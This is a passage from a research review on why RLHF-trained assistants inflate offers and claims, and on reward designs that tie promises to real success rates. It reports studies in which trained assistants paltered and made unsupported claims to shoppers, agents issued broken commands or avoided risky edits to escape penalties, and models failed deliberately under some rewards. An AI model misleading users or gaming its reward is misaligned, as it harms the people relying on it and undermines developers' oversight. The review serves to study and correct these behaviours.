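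The last column shows a limit to this argument. A simulator that overrates the routine rewards any promise large enough to make the user try it, though it gives no extra reward for promising 80% instead of 50%. The assistant would therefore still have a reason to exaggerate just enough to get the user to try the routine.

The simulator must also not be swayed by how the assistant promotes its help, and Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. This works for a television, because its features don't depend on what the assistant says. But the assistant writes a headache routine itself, so the simulator has to read that text. A developer could remove the promise and give the simulator only the steps, but the assistant might still learn to write steps that only look effective to the simulator.

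### Experiments with shoppers, diners and students

Liang and colleagues built three simulated settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops in the shop. The user faced three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see a table listing each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The user had a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the assistant about it, and then chose one option or none.

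The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, the rater and the simulator. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 preference pairs, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. In the shop setting, for example, the simulated customer consulted chatbots at two stores and chose the one with the more satisfactory service. It made this choice right after the conversations when giving immediate feedback, but when giving hindsight feedback it first decided what to buy and learned whether the purchase met its requirement.

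The researchers measured the real benefit separately. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable choice scored

$$U = \frac{\text{lowest price of any suitable option}}{\text{price paid}}$$

In one test, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the more expensive one would score 0.77. An assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended a third television, priced at $1,010, as the cheapest with 8K, although the table didn't list its resolution. An assistant trained with simulated outcomes recommended the $1,438 one, which scored 1.

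The results below are for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common form of RLHF in which the assistant keeps writing new replies and a reward model scores them. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the assistant on the stored comparisons without a reward model.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
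| PPO, simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. By the end of PPO, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because an assistant that keeps writing new replies during training has more chances to discover what pleases the rater.

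Training on simulated outcomes made utility positive under both methods. Most of this improvement remained when the assistant's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes, which supports the argument that the simulator needn't be very good. Satisfaction was lower than with immediate feedback, probably in part because an honest assistant sometimes has to tell customers that nothing in the shop suits them. Results for Llama-3-8B were broadly similar in the restaurant and course settings. Ordinary RLHF raised satisfaction but reduced utility, while training on simulated outcomes raised utility.

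The effects also reached beyond shopping. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B only on the shopping task, then tested it on HaluEval, a set of tests for spotting made-up information. Its accuracy on the question-answering part fell from 57% to 50% after training with immediate feedback and was 58% after training with simulated outcomes. Learning to overstate products could therefore affect how an assistant handles facts elsewhere, though this doesn't show that it would affect how the assistant words its offers.

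### How real people rated the assistants

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained by DPO, one using immediate feedback and the other using simulated outcomes. Participants asked about a required feature and the price, received replies the model had written beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

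| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two assistants differed by only 0.05, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 100 people per assistant. A company that asked customers for a rating at the end of the chat would have missed a large problem that it would have seen if it had waited until they had unpacked the television.

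These people had no money at stake. They judged the finished assistants, and their ratings were not used in training. To check the simulated rater, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios in another study. The model chose the same store as the majority every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%.

A rater who knows the outcome can still be misled about the options they didn't choose. In most of the experiments, the customer learned only about the product they had bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. One assistant trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 one also had them. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and never learned about the cheaper one, so they had no reason to complain. An assistant could also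 earn good ratings for a headache routine that works fairly well while failing to mention a painkiller that works better. Showing the rater all the options, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, addresses this problem in a simulated shop, but in real life people can't see what would have happened with a remedy they didn't try.

### Vague language and unsupported claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examines how RLHF changed the assistants' language. It borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, and sorts such speech into four main categories. The invented examples below show what each might look like in an offer.

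| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | "A total reset for your head" |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | "Experts say this may help" |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | "Many people have found relief this way" (most did not) |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | "This routine stops migraines" |

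OpenAI's model o3-mini judged whether each reply contained each kind of language. In a check, 1,200 participants made the same judgments and agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. o3-mini matched the majority of participants on 90% of replies for unverified claims and 70% for paltering, and it matched them every time at least 80% gave the same answer. The figures for unverified claims are therefore the most trustworthy, and those for weasel words need particular caution.

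*Machine Bullshit* reports that, in a shopping scenario, RLHF increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative increases or percentage points. For example, from a starting rate of 20%, a relative increase of 55.6% gives 31%, while an increase of 55.6 points gives about 76%.

The reported 55.6 for unverified claims is more likely to be an increase in percentage points than a relative increase. In a related test, the researchers controlled what Llama-3-8B knew about the cheapest product. When the required feature was unspecified, the model told customers that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When the feature was absent, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. These are increases of 64 and 56 points, close to the reported figure. In relative terms,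 these assurances became about four and six times as common. The two tests used different sets of scenarios, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

The model apparently didn't come to believe its own claims. The researchers asked it separately, as a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a measure of its belief, though a crude one. After RLHF, the model much more often claimed that a product had the feature, especially when it gave "yes" a low probability. In the earlier coding experiments, the models' estimates were too high, so correcting them might make offers more accurate. But if training has made an assistant's claims depend less on its estimates, it could have an accurate estimate and still promise too much.

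Weasel words and unverified claims increased together, so an assistant can become vaguer and more misleading at once. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly named two models that had one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 model that "may meet your requirement", although the product table didn't show whether that model had a HEPA filter. The word "may" was accurate, but the assistant used it to recommend a product that might not qualify over one that did.

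This is compatible with the evidence that reward models penalise hedging, because a rater could dislike some hedges and reward others. "I'm not entirely sure" makes an answer less appealing, whereas saying that an unsuitable product "may meet your requirement" makes the product more appealing. Counting hedges is therefore a poor way to find out whether an assistant's offers have become more honest.

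It would also be a mistake to train an assistant simply to avoid what this judge's instructions call weasel words. The instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as warning signs, but "This might ease your headache, and it helps some people" may be the most accurate offer the assistant can make when the success rate is unknown.

Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, seems to have been the most harmful. The researchers estimated the loss in customer utility associated with each kind of language, holding the other three constant. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and the best one scores 1, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 afterwards. Unverified claims were associated with a loss of just over 0.5 both before and after, while weasel words had no clear association with utility after RLHF. Because these are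 associations, something else about the paltering replies could explain part of the loss. But they suggest that a check for false statements would miss much of the harm.

The increases were much smaller outside the shop. In 2,400 scenarios across 100 assistant roles, such as financial adviser and dating coach, the four kinds of language became 7.9 to 9.9% more common (probably percentage points here too). Instructions could have a larger effect. When the researchers told assistants to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training. This supports the previous section's suggestion that a company's hidden instructions may inflate offers.

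Some of these replies ended with offers of help, which the researchers didn't score separately. In one, GPT-4o-mini acted as the adviser for a fund with high risks and opaque strategies, and ended by offering to explain the strategies and "the unique opportunities within the fund".

The project page for *Machine Bullshit* (2025) presents hindsight simulation as a remedy, but the paper reports its four categories of bullshit only before and after ordinary RLHF. The dishwasher example suggests that paltering could survive hindsight simulation, at least when customers see only the outcome of their own choice.

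### Asking raters about the longer term

A cheaper alternative is to ask raters what will help later instead of what they like now. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) did this with replies to personal problems posted on Reddit. Raters ranked the replies first by what the person seeking advice would want now, and then by what would help them make progress, even if it was less comforting.

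One experiment compared the small model Olmo-3-7B with three further-trained versions. One of these first learned when to comfort, challenge or give practical help, then how to do each well. The 159 raters ranked it above the original 49.5% of the time for immediate preference and 56.3% for longer-term help. The gap of 6.8 percentage points has a 95% interval from 2.7 to 11.0, so raters answered the two questions differently. Training on immediate preference would have given the new version no advantage.

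The difference is modest, and it doesn't always appear. In an earlier experiment with 178 raters, models that imitated Reddit users' replies lost to the original on both questions, winning about a quarter of the time on each. Raters in the later experiment also rated the new version's advice slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, even though AI judges had predicted less harm.

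More importantly, both rankings are predictions. A rater who estimates longer-term help before anyone has tried the advice is still supplying what Liang and colleagues call foresight. Asking about longer-term help makes comfort count for less, but a rater who believes "this will stop your headaches for good" should rank that offer higher on this question. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked raters to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently for several months. This makes the judgement more concrete, but it leaves out people who would give up.

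There is much less evidence from people using assistants in daily life. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation straight away and again after a related event. Someone who asked about holiday destinations might get the second request when a booking confirmation arrives. Eight people used the extension for two weeks, producing 182 conversations and 71 follow-ups. Trust ratings changed between the two occasions, mostly downwards, which participants attributed to things like checking other sources.

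The fall in trust is what one would expect if first ratings are too generous, but the evidence is weak. The change had a p-value of 0.045, and trust was one of six qualities that users rated. If nothing had really changed and the six tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about a quarter of the time. Some second ratings were also still predictions, because a booking confirmation comes before the holiday.

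In a larger study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations the researchers had flagged as potentially disempowering, for example because Claude might be distorting the user's beliefs. This is a less direct hint, because many of those conversations involved flattery, and users may have been approving of that rather than of inflated promises.

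### From televisions to headaches

The shop experiments show that immediate ratings can teach an assistant to mislead people, but the effect is probably smaller in products such as ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues trained small models, now several generations old, on one narrow task with satisfaction as the only goal. A company that also rewards accuracy, or tells raters to check claims, would weaken the incentive to mislead. But raters can't check whether a suggested routine will stop a user's future headache, so the incentive may be harder to remove for offers than for facts.

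Product features also differ from the results of advice. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the table usually showed which, but no table can show whether a breathing exercise will work for a particular person. The closest match in the experiments is the condition that left the feature unspecified, where the assistant's rate of unfounded assurances reached 84.5%. This suggests that a lack of information doesn't keep an assistant from overpromising.

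Hindsight feedback is noisier when results are uncertain. If a routine works for 30% of people and each rater sees only one outcome, about three raters in ten will still see a promise of certain relief come true. Training would need many outcomes for each kind of offer before the failures outweighed the lucky successes.

Benefits that arrive slowly add a further difficulty. Suppose the benefit at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and later benefits count less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps changes the measured difference between two assistants by at most

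$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

If a step is a day and $\gamma = 0.99$, a rating after one week would, in the worst case, miss 92% of the largest possible difference, and a rating after 300 days would miss 5%. A headache routine shows its effect within hours, so a rating the same evening would capture nearly all of that effect. But if the assistant offered "a plan to fix your sleep for good", a rating the next morning would be little better than one at the end of the chat.

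Simulating users avoids the wait for real outcomes, but simulated people may not react as real ones do. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested models that played students with a particular misconception. The models responded in much the same way whether or not the feedback addressed that misconception, often by dropping the role and solving the problem afresh. A model playing a user with a headache might similarly use its own medical knowledge. It would then be harder to mislead than a real user, so its ratings would understate the harm a bold promise does.

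The most serious risk is a simulator that shares the assistant's optimism. In the shop, using the assistant's own model as the simulator did little harm, but it only had to judge whether a product met a requirement. Predicting whether advice will work is much harder, and in the experiments described earlier, models that simulated people often overstated the effects of treatments. If the assistant and the simulator have both learned from the same enthusiastic articles that a routine "works wonders", simulated users will recover and the inflated offer will earn a good rating. Liang and colleagues' argument covers errors that the assistant can't influence, but those errors can still do harm. A developer could measure a simulator's optimism by following up a sample of real users and comparing their results with the simulated ones.

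## How could training tie offers to realistic success rates?

For an assistant's offers to match known success rates, its training reward has to depend on what it promised as well as on the result. If a developer rewards the assistant whenever a headache ends, it gets the same reward for promising certain relief as for promising a 30% chance. Researchers have built rewards that account for both promise and result for answers to questions and for agents' tasks. Nobody seems to have used them to train closing offers, so how well they would work there can only be inferred from related work.

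### Rewarding the honest probability

Suppose the help succeeds with probability $p$ and the assistant states the probability as $q$. The Brier score charges the assistant $(1-q)^2$ after a success and $q^2$ after a failure. On average, it pays

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The assistant can't change $p(1-p)$ by stating a different number. The other part, $(q-p)^2$, is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest when the assistant states $p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

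As the only reward, though, the Brier score would encourage useless help. An assistant that offers a routine certain to fail, and admits it, pays nothing. An assistant that honestly offers a routine with a 30% success rate pays 0.21 on average. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a point for success. With $y = 1$ for success and 0 for failure, the reward and its average are

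$$R = y - (q-y)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If a routine works 30% of the time, stating a 90% success rate earns a reward of 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, while stating 30% earns 0.09. Accurate offers earn more when the routine works more often, so training also rewards the assistant for improving the routine.

This reward has a natural interpretation for offers. Suppose that relief is worth 1 point to everyone, that trying the routine costs each user some amount $t$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that users accept if the stated chance exceeds their cost. The average net benefit is then

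$$\int_0^q (y - t)\,dt = qy - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}R$$

An inflated offer leads some users to try help that isn't worth their effort, while an overly modest one puts off users who would find it worthwhile to try. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this link, which lets a developer give some levels of effort more weight than others.

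### Charging for the user's time

Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions it had to answer, but an assistant can choose whether to make an offer. Under their reward, an honest offer with probability $p$ of success receives $p^2$ on average. This is never negative, so the reward never discourages an honest offer, however poor. An assistant could end every reply with a trick that works for one person in a hundred, state those odds, and still receive an average of 0.0001 per offer. Everyone would have to read these offers, including the people who decline them.

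One solution is to subtract a fixed cost $k$ for every offer and give zero for making none. This extension is the reference's own calculation, and nobody seems to have tested it. The average reward becomes

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2 - k$$

The penalty $k$ doesn't depend on $q$, so an honest offer still scores best, but it is now worthwhile only if $p > \sqrt{k}$. With a penalty of 0.09, help that works less than 30% of the time isn't worth offering.

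| True success rate | Reward for stating it honestly | Reward for stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

In the last row, if 90% of these headaches would have ended anyway, the assistant earns 0.72 for help that adds nothing. A developer who knows the unaided rate $b$ could also subtract $b^2$, the reward for an honest forecast of unaided recovery. If 20% of headaches end without help, the routine must then work more than 36% of the time, because $p^2$ has to exceed $b^2 + k = 0.04 + 0.09$. Choosing $k$ requires judging how much the user's attention is worth.

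The company Cursor already penalizes unwanted suggestions when it trains the model that proposes a programmer's next edit in its code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns nothing. The average reward for a suggestion is $p - 0.25$, where $p$ is the chance of acceptance, so the model should stay silent when that chance is below 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before, given the same number of opportunities.

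Acceptance is a reasonable measure for code because the programmer sees the edit before accepting it, but a user who accepts an offer of a headache routine has seen only the promise. Rewarding acceptance in that case would favour "instant migraine hack" over an honest description, so the reward needs to depend on what happens after the user accepts.

### Results on questions and tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the facts needed to answer. The model gave its confidence after answering.

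| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | ECE on six other sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Success minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so a developer who wants calibrated health offers would probably need to train on outcomes from health advice.

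In July 2026, Tan and colleagues compared many reward functions using three small models. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence in nearly every test. On one set of maths problems, a model trained that way was right 67% of the time, but its average confidence was 99%. When trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, it was also right 67% of the time, with an average confidence of 69%.

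That near-perfect average combined two opposite errors. On the easiest third of the problems, the model was right 95% of the time and 86% confident. On the hardest third, it was right 31% of the time and 50% confident. An assistant with a similar pattern would have almost no inflation gap overall but would still oversell the help most likely to fail. Developers should therefore check easy and difficult offers separately. They could also choose a reward that penalises overstatement more than understatement. One such reward left average confidence on these problems 4 percentage points below accuracy, an error that might be acceptable for health advice.

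Giving honesty too much weight relative to success can also teach a model to fail on purpose. If a developer doubles the squared-error penalty but still gives one point for success, an honest answer earns $2p^2 - p$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. The model then does better by deliberately failing with zero confidence, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues observed this in practice. On questions with missing paragraphs, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, compared with rewarding correctness alone. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on another. Some models trained on rewards of this kind answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

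Hathidara's experiment, in which a small agent learned to recognise tasks it would fail, is closer to making an offer because the agent forecast the result of work it hadn't finished. Hathidara scored the confidence the agent stated at each step against the eventual outcome. In simulated household tasks, training lowered average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the reward, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from learning that success was rare. The agent also became somewhat better at ranking its chances. Among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, 56 to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. It completed about as many tasks as before.

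Even with a sound reward, the training algorithm can make a model overconfident. GRPO, which is widely used, has a model respond several times to the same prompt, compares each reward with the average, and divides the difference by the rewards' standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division makes models overconfident when they forecast chance outcomes. In a simulation, the model learned to predict 1% whenever the true chance was below 50%, and 99% whenever it was above. Such a model would describe a headache routine that works for 60% of people as almost certain to work.

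Once most of the forecasts for a prompt are above 50%, the rewards vary more after a failure than after a success. Dividing by this larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, so the forecasts rise further. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, the calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.002 in the simulation and from 0.29 to 0.04 on the results of real gene-editing experiments. A developer who has used GRPO only for maths, where answers are either right or wrong, might not expect this problem when training a model to make forecasts about headaches.

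### From a number to a sentence

Accurate percentages don't guarantee accurate wording, so the developer can also reward the model when readers draw accurate conclusions from its text. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, did this with paragraphs about factual topics.

"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes a way to train Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, Llama wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request. Another model merged these into one paragraph, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama learned to imitate the merged versions. Then Llama wrote a paragraph, and a reader model used it to answer a related question, giving a probability to each possible answer. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Human readers made better-calibrated forecasts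 from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be accurate, and their forecasts were at least as accurate.

The reader model would estimate an offer's chance of success from the assistant's whole reply, as the test readers described earlier would. That estimate would become $q$ in the reward, even if the offer contains no probability word.

Band and colleagues' logarithmic reward would be risky here because an assistant writes the routine it offers and so affects whether the routine works, whereas what Llama writes about a trivia question doesn't change the answer. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty and can give a model more reward for failing deliberately. Their own reward avoids this incentive.

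The developer also needs to check the reader model against human readers, or the assistant will learn to write for the model instead of for people. Band and colleagues had an easier task here because many of their model's statements contained explicit percentages.

Later work has extended the method. *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to give each sentence a numerical confidence score, so a closing offer would get one too. However, the offer could still sound like a guarantee even if its score were accurate. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds confidence rewards to ordinary training without a separate confidence model, and then uses only the most confident answers. The trained model could answer more questions at a low error rate. An assistant could decide which offers to make in the same way.

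### Where the outcomes could come from

Automatic tests make programming tasks the easiest source of outcomes, but most personal advice has no such test.

To learn whether advice worked, the developer could follow up with users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent partly on whether users keep its edits and whether they send dissatisfied follow-ups. The company can release an updated version every five hours. In a comparison with the earlier version, users kept the updated version's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. A kept edit is better evidence of success than an accepted suggestion, because the user has had time to find its faults. An assistant that gave advice about a headache could similarly ask later whether the headache ended, although missing replies could bias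 the results.

When a good trial has tested a piece of advice, the developer can score the assistant's promise against the trial's success rate instead of individual outcomes, so that an inflated promise isn't rewarded because one user happened to recover. But few tips have been tested in trials, and a trial's success rate may not apply to the user who is asking.

Model forecasts could cover the remaining offers. Forecasts of economic experiments have been accurate enough to be useful, though training on optimistic forecasts would make the assistant optimistic too. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) raises the further concern that the usual method of learning from preferences between pairs of replies can make a model's forecasts less accurate. It would be safer to take forecasts from a copy of the model that hasn't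 had this training. The paper also suggests describing one action in two equivalent ways and comparing the forecasts. If a forecaster gives the same steps a higher chance of success when they are called an "instant migraine hack" than when they are called a "breathing exercise", the promotional wording is affecting its forecast.

A sensible approach would use tests where they exist and forecasts for most other offers, then correct the forecasts using real outcomes from a random sample of users.

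### Cheaper measures

For developers who can't retrain a model, prompting is the easiest alternative, but the evidence that it works is weak. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, prompting the model to analyse uncertainty hardly reduced its calibration error. Prompts may work better against words such as "instant" and "foolproof", which an assistant can drop without estimating a success rate.

Rewriting the reply afterwards gives more control. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's confidence in an answer, then corrects the estimate by Platt scaling, using past results. It retrieves the five hedging phrases that best match the corrected figure, and a language model uses these to rewrite the answer. The phrases come from a list that records how confident other models rated each one as sounding and how much those ratings varied.

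The best version estimated confidence by generating 20 answers to the same question and counting how many agreed. When Yeh and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same kind of question, it reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45 to 59%, as judged by model readers. It also did better than telling the model to hedge. But agreement between answers would be a poor guide to whether health advice works, because an assistant could suggest the same useless routine 20 times. For offers, the developer would have to replace agreement with a recorded or forecast success rate.

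A fixed wording scale is simpler still. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models classify their confidence in their answers using ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0 to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90 to 100%. If an assistant always used such a scale, a developer could easily compare each phrase with the success rate of the offers that used it. But this scale was written for models, and many readers might reverse "Chances are slight" (20 to 30%) and "Unlikely" (30 to 40%). A scale for users needs testing on users, and when the rate is known, "about three people in ten" is clearer than either phrase.

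### Ways the assistant could exploit the reward

This reward discourages needless hedging, which addresses the most obvious worry, that the assistant will hedge everything. If an assistant succeeds at making tables 98% of the time but words the offer so that readers expect 60%, it loses $0.38^2$, or about 0.14 points. The assistant also earns more by distinguishing between users. Suppose again that a routine ends 45% of mild headaches and 15% of severe ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. If 0.09 is deducted for each offer, an assistant that tells everyone 30% earns nothing on average. One that offers the routine only for mild headaches, and states 45%, earns about 0.06 per user. If the assistant can't tell the two groups apart, the best estimate it can honestly give is 30% for everyone.

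Vagueness is harder to prevent. Band and colleagues noticed that their models made more correct but imprecise claims. For example, one model's biography of a racing-car designer expressed certainty about his "profound impact" on the sport. An assistant might likewise make offers too vague to score, or promise so little that success is guaranteed, as in an offer of "a routine that takes five minutes".

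To prevent both, the developer should decide what counts as success before the assistant writes the offer, based on what the user wants. If the user wants a headache gone, the reader has to estimate the chance of that, however vague the offer's wording. Some good offers, such as an offer to talk through a bereavement, have no measurable goal. It would be better to leave those out of this reward and have people review them.

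An assistant could also offer only easy things. An offer to make a table succeeds 98% of the time and earns $0.98^2 - 0.09 = 0.87$, while the headache routine earns nothing. Cursor's coding agent similarly learned to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent issued broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor began counting the broken commands as failures and adjusted the reward for edits.

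For offers, the developer could multiply the reward by the value $v$ of success to the user:

$$v\left[p^2 - (q-p)^2\right] - k$$

The assistant still does best by reporting its honest estimate, and valuable long shots become worth offering. With $k = 0.09$, an offer with an honestly estimated 10% chance of settling an open conjecture is worth making if the result is valued at more than nine times an ordinary success. Someone has to decide how much each result is worth, and an assistant trained on those values will favour whatever the developer has overvalued.

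Users' preference for confidence poses a different problem, because developers will normally combine this reward with one based on ratings. Suppose the rating part adds $a$ points for each unit of confidence that readers infer. The assistant then maximises $p^2 - (q-p)^2 + aq$, and its best choice is

$$q = p + \frac{a}{2}$$

as long as this doesn't exceed 1. With $a = 0.2$, every such offer would promise 10 percentage points too much. Giving the honesty part four times the weight would reduce the excess to 2.5 points. The developer could also collect ratings after the outcome is known, as Liang and colleagues did. Some users may still prefer a competitor that promises more, and no scoring rule can prevent that.

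If the promise affects the result, the reward also no longer guarantees that an exactly calibrated promise is the best one. In the earlier invented example, a routine promised to work with probability $q$ had a success rate of $0.27 + 0.1q$, because expectation relieved some pain. The calibrated promise is 30%, but the assistant gets the most reward by promising about 34%, which raises the success rate to 30.4%. The gap between the two promises is small because expectation has only a small effect on the result.

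### Rewriting an inflated offer

Consider the offer "Want a 5-minute routine to stop your headache, even if it's severe?" Suppose 45% of mild headaches end within an hour with the routine and 30% without it. For severe headaches, the figures are 15% and 10%. After subtracting the penalty of 0.09 and the square of the unaided rate, the assistant scores about 0.02 for an honest offer when the headache is mild and about −0.08 when it is severe.

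The assistant could write to the person with a mild headache: "Would you like a five-minute routine? About 45 in 100 people with mild headaches are pain-free an hour after doing it, compared with 30 in 100 who do nothing." The user then knows how long the routine takes, what result it might bring and when, and how much it improves on doing nothing. The assistant should not volunteer the routine to the person with a severe headache. If that person asks for it, the assistant can provide it and say that it seldom ends a severe headache.

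Usually the assistant won't have such figures. It could write: "I can give you a five-minute breathing exercise. It may help you relax, but I don't know of good evidence that it stops headaches." If the exercise fails and the user wants another, the next offer should be more modest: "I can suggest a different one, but I expect less from it because the first didn't help."
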